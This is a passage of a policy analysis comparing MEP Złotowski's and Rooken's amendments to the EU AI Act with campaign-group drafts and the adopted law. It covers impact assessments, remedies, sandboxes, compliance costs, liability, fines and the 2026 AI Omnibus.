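He took this list almost word for word from EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a set of draft amendments by several campaign groups. His main change was to replace the effect on the environment with risks to health. He also left out EDRi's requirements that an organisation not use a system if it could not find adequate ways to reduce the risks, and that it give equality bodies, data protection agencies and others six weeks to comment. Under Rooken's version, a benefits office could publish a study showing that its software discriminated, describe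 a remedy that was unlikely to work, and switch the software on, unless another law prevented it.

Złotowski's amendment 2081 has much in common with the same draft, but says that a user "may" conduct the assessment and "may" publish the results, which organisations can do without a law. Other parts of his text make sense only if the assessment is compulsory. He wanted users to repeat it at least every three years, and he referred to an "obligation" in a second paragraph of Article 51, although the Commission's proposal had no such paragraph. EDRi's draft cites the same paragraph. Somebody probably took a text that made the assessment compulsory and changed the verbs to make it optional.

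There is a case for exempting small firms from the assessment. A shop with five employees that buys a recruitment tool knows little about how it works, and may just copy an assessment from the seller. Data protection law also requires a separate impact assessment for many such tools. EDRi and Złotowski both provided for combining the two assessments, but Rooken did not. A law could address these problems by exempting small firms, whereas making the assessment optional lets banks and police forces skip it too.

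Parliament chose a compulsory assessment. According to an open letter from the campaign group Avaaz, the version in Parliament's mandate covered state and private uses of the systems in Annex III. Governments resisted it in the trilogues. Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, objected that weakening the assessment would make rights harder to enforce, because people bring discrimination claims against the organisation that uses a system.

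Article 27 of the Act requires the assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so most private employers are exempt. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) criticises the Act because users must list the risks but need not judge whether they are acceptable, and because, late in the process, negotiators removed the duty to consult outsiders. The Act is therefore stricter than Złotowski's amendment but covers far fewer organisations than Rooken's.

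### Notification, explanation and remedies

Rooken's amendment on remedies, Amendment 2604, has surprisingly little detail. It reads "Create a comprehensive remedies framework for affected persons", and then lists a right to complain, a right to collective action and a right to information. This is an instruction to whoever drafts the law, and a court could not apply it. EDRi's *Ensure rights and redress for people impacted by AI systems* (2022) called for similar rights, and its accompanying draft set them out in full articles, with a three-month deadline for regulators and compensation for damage.

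Amendment 2605 is more precise. It gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on the automated output of a high-risk system. EU data protection law already contains a similar right, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Rooken's version had no exceptions, but the word "solely" excludes many decisions in which a person formally approves what the software recommends.

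Złotowski's amendment 1149 also covered those decisions. Anyone subject to a significant decision made "by or with the assistance of" a high-risk system would receive an explanation of the system's role, the personal data behind the decision and their rights. The explanation would have to come with the decision, whereas EDRi's draft required one only on request. If it was missing, the person could ask for it, and the organisation would have to tell them within seven days how it had assessed the request. The amendment made an exception for some criminal investigations.

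Złotowski's exemption for systems that only make recommendations would have undone much of this. A rejected job applicant, for example, would have had no right to an explanation if a recruiter had formally made the decision. Under his text, people would also have been told about a right to complain to the national authority, but neither the Commission's proposal nor his other amendments created that right.

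Amendment 1147 would have required organisations to tell people when an AI system assessed them, made predictions about them or recommended goods and information to them, whether or not the system was high-risk. This would have covered a bookshop's website that suggests novels. EDRi's draft had a similar clause, and its supporters included a group from each man's country, Panoptykon in Poland and Bits of Freedom in the Netherlands. This does not show that either group approached Złotowski or Rooken.

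Amendment 2254 required public authorities to register each use of an AI system in the EU database. Its literal wording covered every AI system, including an office's spam filter.

The mandate included rights to complain, to receive an explanation, to bring collective actions and to challenge the regulator in court. The Act keeps the first three but limits collective actions to consumers. Under Article 86, a person can request an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements if it significantly affects him and he believes it harms his health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. These duties are similar to Złotowski's, but narrower.

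Article 49 requires public authorities to register their use of most systems in Annex III. Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public part of the database, an exception that Złotowski's amendment did not include. AlgorithmWatch (2024) objects that journalists and affected people therefore cannot check the uses that most threaten rights.

The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. Many of the other protections will apply later than planned because the AI Omnibus defers rules on high-risk systems. The version that the joint committee approved in March 2026 also added a ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*.

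## Regulatory sandboxes, small firms and the cost of compliance

After the committee vote of May 2023, the ECR Group listed regulatory sandboxes and help for small firms among the ECR proposals included in the compromise text. Both ideas had already been in the Commission's proposal two years earlier. Złotowski sought few changes to the sandbox rules. He put much more effort into reducing the duties of companies of any size that sell high-risk systems.

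### Who proposed the sandboxes

Article 53 of the Commission's proposal allowed national authorities to run sandboxes. Article 55 gave small firms priority access to the sandboxes, a channel for questions about the law, and lower certification fees.

In the joint committee, Złotowski tabled two amendments to Article 53 (2297 and 2332) and none to Article 55. These are probably the same as his amendments 766 and 770 in the legal affairs committee. Amendment 766 would have deleted the words "for a limited time" from the description of sandbox testing. Amendment 770 would have deleted a requirement that national authorities "coordinate their activities", though they would still have had to cooperate within the new European board.

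Without a time limit, a firm with a slow project, such as diagnostic software that needs years of trials, could have stayed in a sandbox longer, but it could also have occupied a regulator's staff indefinitely. Deleting the duty to coordinate would have changed almost nothing. The Act contains both phrases Złotowski wanted to remove.

His most practical amendment for small firms was to an article about national authorities. The Commission had said that member states "may" set up a central contact point for companies. Amendment 2587 made the contact point compulsory and added that companies should be able to reach it electronically. The Act also requires a single contact point in each country.

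Robert Roos, an ECR member from Rooken's party JA21, did more on Article 55. He followed the Act for the group in the industry committee. Parltrack's *Activities of Robert ROOS related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows that his amendments replaced "small-scale providers" with "SMEs" throughout the article. The Commission's term covered only firms with fewer than 50 employees, while "SMEs" includes firms with up to 249, so a developer with 120 employees would have gained priority access. The Act uses "SMEs", but three liberals had tabled the same change in the legal affairs committee a week before Roos.

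Members of other groups and governments were working on these articles too. Eva Maydell of the centre-right called for stronger sandboxes and more help for small firms in the European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), dated 3 March. The French presidency circulated its own rewritten sandbox articles for a meeting a week later (Council of the EU, 2022).

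Parliament's mandate went well beyond the Commission's text. It required every member state to set up at least one sandbox, made access free for small firms and start-ups, and protected participants from fines if they followed the regulator's guidance in good faith. In the fifth recital, Parliament also promised a particular focus on small firms and start-ups. Neither Złotowski nor Roos had tabled any of the three sandbox changes. The ECR Group may have argued for them in the closed meetings, but its claim to have proposed sandboxes is wrong.

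It could have made a better claim about research. In March 2022 Złotowski proposed exempting AI systems developed and used only for scientific research, and the Act has an exemption in nearly the same words. The Council also wanted this exemption.

### What compliance costs

The Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the requirements would cost a provider €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is at most 9 per cent of the system's value. The cost is much higher for a firm without a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A firm with ten employees may have to recover that from a single product, whereas a large software company can spread it over dozens.

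This is a good argument for helping small firms, but most of Złotowski's amendments would have lightened the duties of large companies just as much. Consumers have reason to object, because the company pays for testing while other people bear most of the harm if it tests too little. Those people usually cannot inspect the system or choose another one. A patient, for example, doesn't choose the software that reads her scan, and a misreading harms her just as much if the developer is small. Simpler paperwork for small firms is therefore easier to defend than lower safety standards.

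### Risk, oversight and standards

Article 9 of the proposal required providers to reduce the dangers of a high-risk system until the remaining risk was acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Amendment 1607 allowed them to take the system's expected benefits into account. It also seems to have dropped the separate judgement on each hazard, although the exact wording is hard to establish from Parltrack's merged text.

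EU law on medical devices also weighs risks against benefits, but there both fall on the patient. When a bank uses a model to decide on loans, it gains from fewer defaults, while the errors harm the applicants who are wrongly refused. Amendment 1607 did not specify whose benefits counted. The Act keeps the judgement on each hazard and does not mention benefits here.

The Commission also wanted providers to design out risks "as far as possible". Złotowski's amendment 1620 required this only as far as was commercially reasonable and technologically feasible. Some limit is sensible, because the Commission's wording could require a company to spend a million euros to prevent a trivial error. But "commercially reasonable" compares the cost of a safeguard with the company's business instead of with the harm. A provider with thin margins could leave in place a fault that a richer competitor would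 have to fix. British workplace safety law has a better test, under which an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Act limits the duty to what is "technically feasible", which is similar to Złotowski's technical condition, but it does not include his commercial one.

Amendment 1668 is easier to support. The Commission's proposal let banks include the AI risk assessment in the risk procedures they already followed under banking law. Złotowski proposed extending this option to any AI system for which other EU law already required a specific risk assessment. A manufacturer of surgical robots could have written one assessment instead of two, though a safety assessment may need new sections on matters such as discrimination. Article 9 of the Act now has a similar rule.

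His proposals on human oversight varied by committee. In the transport committee, amendment 218 required oversight only where it had "proven added value", which a provider would show through more accurate results. Amendment 228 applied a similar condition to the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. In the joint committee, he put the idea only in recitals, through amendments 548 and 641, and did not amend the article on oversight.

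Human oversight doesn't always improve accuracy, since an overseer can approve every recommendation and people sometimes overrule a machine that was right. But an overseer may also notice that a client is using the system for the wrong purpose, or stop it after a cyberattack. A provider would also struggle to prove the value of oversight before anyone had used the system, so amendment 218 might have left the riskiest period with the least supervision. The Act requires oversight for all high-risk systems, but how much depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

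Złotowski's Amendment 2129 would have deleted Article 41, which allowed the Commission to write "common specifications". These substitute for harmonised standards, the technical documents that European standards bodies draw up and that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. Industry experts do much of the work in those bodies, and a company might reasonably prefer their standards to rules written by officials. But consumer groups have fewer people to send to the meetings, and the bodies can miss their deadlines, as they did with the AI Act. If Parliament had accepted the deletion, the Commission would have had no way to fill the gap. The Act keeps the power but limits it to cases such as a late or inadequate standard.

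### Trade secrets

Amendment 1777 would have let a provider share logs containing trade secrets only with public authorities. A hospital investigating a wrong diagnosis might then have been unable to see its own system's logs. The amendment also fits badly with Złotowski's proposal that organisations explain decisions to the people affected, since organisations may need the logs to do so.

Amendments 3260 and 3262 went further by letting providers omit parts of the technical documentation they prepare for regulators if those parts would disclose confidential information. Regulators and certification bodies already had a duty of secrecy, which Złotowski wanted to strengthen, so there was little reason to also withhold a system's design from them. Another of his amendments, 2681, changed their "full" access to training data to "sufficient" access.

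Amendment 2630 kept trade secrets and source code out of the EU database, which is mostly public. The amendment was harmless because the Commission had never planned to publish source code there.

### Who answers when something goes wrong

Złotowski wanted to limit a provider's responsibility after it sold a system. Under amendment 1878, the provider would be responsible for the system's compliance after the sale only to the extent that it still had actual control over the relevant parts. Under amendment 2041, users would bear "sole responsibility" if they did not follow the instructions.

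A provider cannot watch thousands of customers, and a customer that ignores a clear warning should not be able to hold the provider responsible. But the provider writes the instructions. If a recruitment tool works badly on foreign qualifications, its provider could fix the fault or tell employers not to use the tool for such applicants. It could choose the instruction because that is cheaper, even if it knows that most employers will ignore it. The Commission's proposal addressed this by requiring providers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Amendment 1607 kept those words but made them subject to the provider's own terms and licence restrictions.

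Under the test of actual control, a company that runs its model on its own servers would have remained responsible for it, because it can correct the model at any time. A company that delivers software for the customer to install could have argued that its responsibility ended at delivery. But some faults appear only after delivery, for example when a hospital's patients come to differ from the people in the training data, and often only the developer can correct them.

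Złotowski's Amendment 2070 required users to monitor performance, record malfunctions and report to the provider any they could not resolve. The Act places comparable duties on deployers and requires them to follow the instructions for use, but it does not make them solely responsible if they fail to do so.

The Commission addressed compensation for injured people in a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Złotowski opposed it in 2025 as premature and unnecessary, and the Commission withdrew it that year.

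Opponents of the directive could point to the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove fault under these rules, but the rules cover only death, injury, property damage and data loss, not discrimination. A job applicant rejected by a biased program therefore still has to rely on national law, and may find it hard to prove what the program did.

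### Fines

In the legal affairs committee, Złotowski's amendments 890, 891 and 894 proposed halving all three of the Commission's maximum fines. The highest, for banned practices and breaches of the data requirements, would have fallen from €30 million or 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover to €15 million or 3 per cent, whichever was higher. In the same document, Emmanuel Maurel of The Left proposed €50 million or 10 per cent.

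For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fines would have been:

| Breach | Commission | Złotowski | Parliament's mandate | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €120 million | €60 million | €140 million | €140 million |
| Data requirements | €120 million | €60 million | €80 million | €60 million |
| Most other duties | €80 million | €40 million | €40 million | €60 million |
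| Incorrect information to authorities | €40 million | €20 million | €20 million | €20 million |

The mandate matched Złotowski's figures for most other duties and for incorrect information. Parliament moved in the opposite direction only on banned practices. This pattern is defensible because a company can more easily break a documentation rule by mistake than build a social scoring system by mistake.

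Halving the maximum fine would have done little for small firms. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could have faced a fine of €30 million under the Commission's proposal and €15 million under Złotowski's, and either would have bankrupted it. The Act instead applies the lower of the two limits to small and medium-sized firms, so this start-up's maximum fine for a banned practice is 7 per cent of its turnover, or €350,000. In the industry committee, Roos had suggested giving companies two months to supply missing information before an authority could fine them for the omission.

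In the joint committee, Złotowski's amendment 2822 would have ruled out any penalty under the AI Act if an authority had already imposed a data protection fine. His concern was fair, since one badly designed system can break both laws. But the amendment would have applied whatever the size of the earlier fine. A lender fined €100,000 by a data protection authority for an unclear privacy notice might have escaped a much larger fine for never testing its credit model. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already limits double punishment for the same conduct. Under the Act, authorities take earlier fines for the same conduct into account but may still add their own.

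He was less protective of EU institutions. He asked that the European Data Protection Supervisor consider factors such as intent, previous breaches and financial gain when fining them, in wording taken from the EU's data protection law.

### The AI Omnibus of 2026

The ECR Group's shadow rapporteur for the AI Omnibus was Piotr Müller, a Polish member of Złotowski's party. The European Parliament's committee report lists Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara as the rapporteurs. The joint committee approved their report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe, and the ECR Group supported it. The plenary approved the report on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Parliament's announcement.

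The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start only when standards and other supporting tools were ready. The rapporteurs preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan for. The European Outdoor Group, a trade association, welcomed this change in *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus*. Under the final law, the rules apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. In 2022, Złotowski had not asked for a later start.

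The Omnibus is closer to his aims on overlapping laws. Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* described a plan to give product-specific laws precedence over the AI Act. That would go further than amendment 1668, which only let companies combine their risk assessments. The final law also amends the EU's machinery regulation.

The Omnibus simplifies documentation for small firms. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) extended the existing help to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized firm but have fewer than 750 employees, and the final law includes them. This help is more targeted than most of what Złotowski proposed, because large companies do not benefit.

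The ECR Group had supported the committee's version but did not support the text negotiated with the Council. In June it tabled eleven amendments, at least one of which Złotowski co-signed, and announced that it would abstain. Parliament normally votes first on the negotiated text, and other amendments fall if it passes. The DPO Centre (2026), a data protection consultancy, reported that the text passed on 16 June. Members therefore never voted on the eleven amendments.

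The Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules would have started to apply. Without it, companies would have had to meet requirements for which the standards were not ready, and small firms would have found it hardest to pay for advice on what the law meant. The delay also lets more systems avoid the rules, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a recruitment program in November 2027 may be able to keep it outside the high-risk rules for years.
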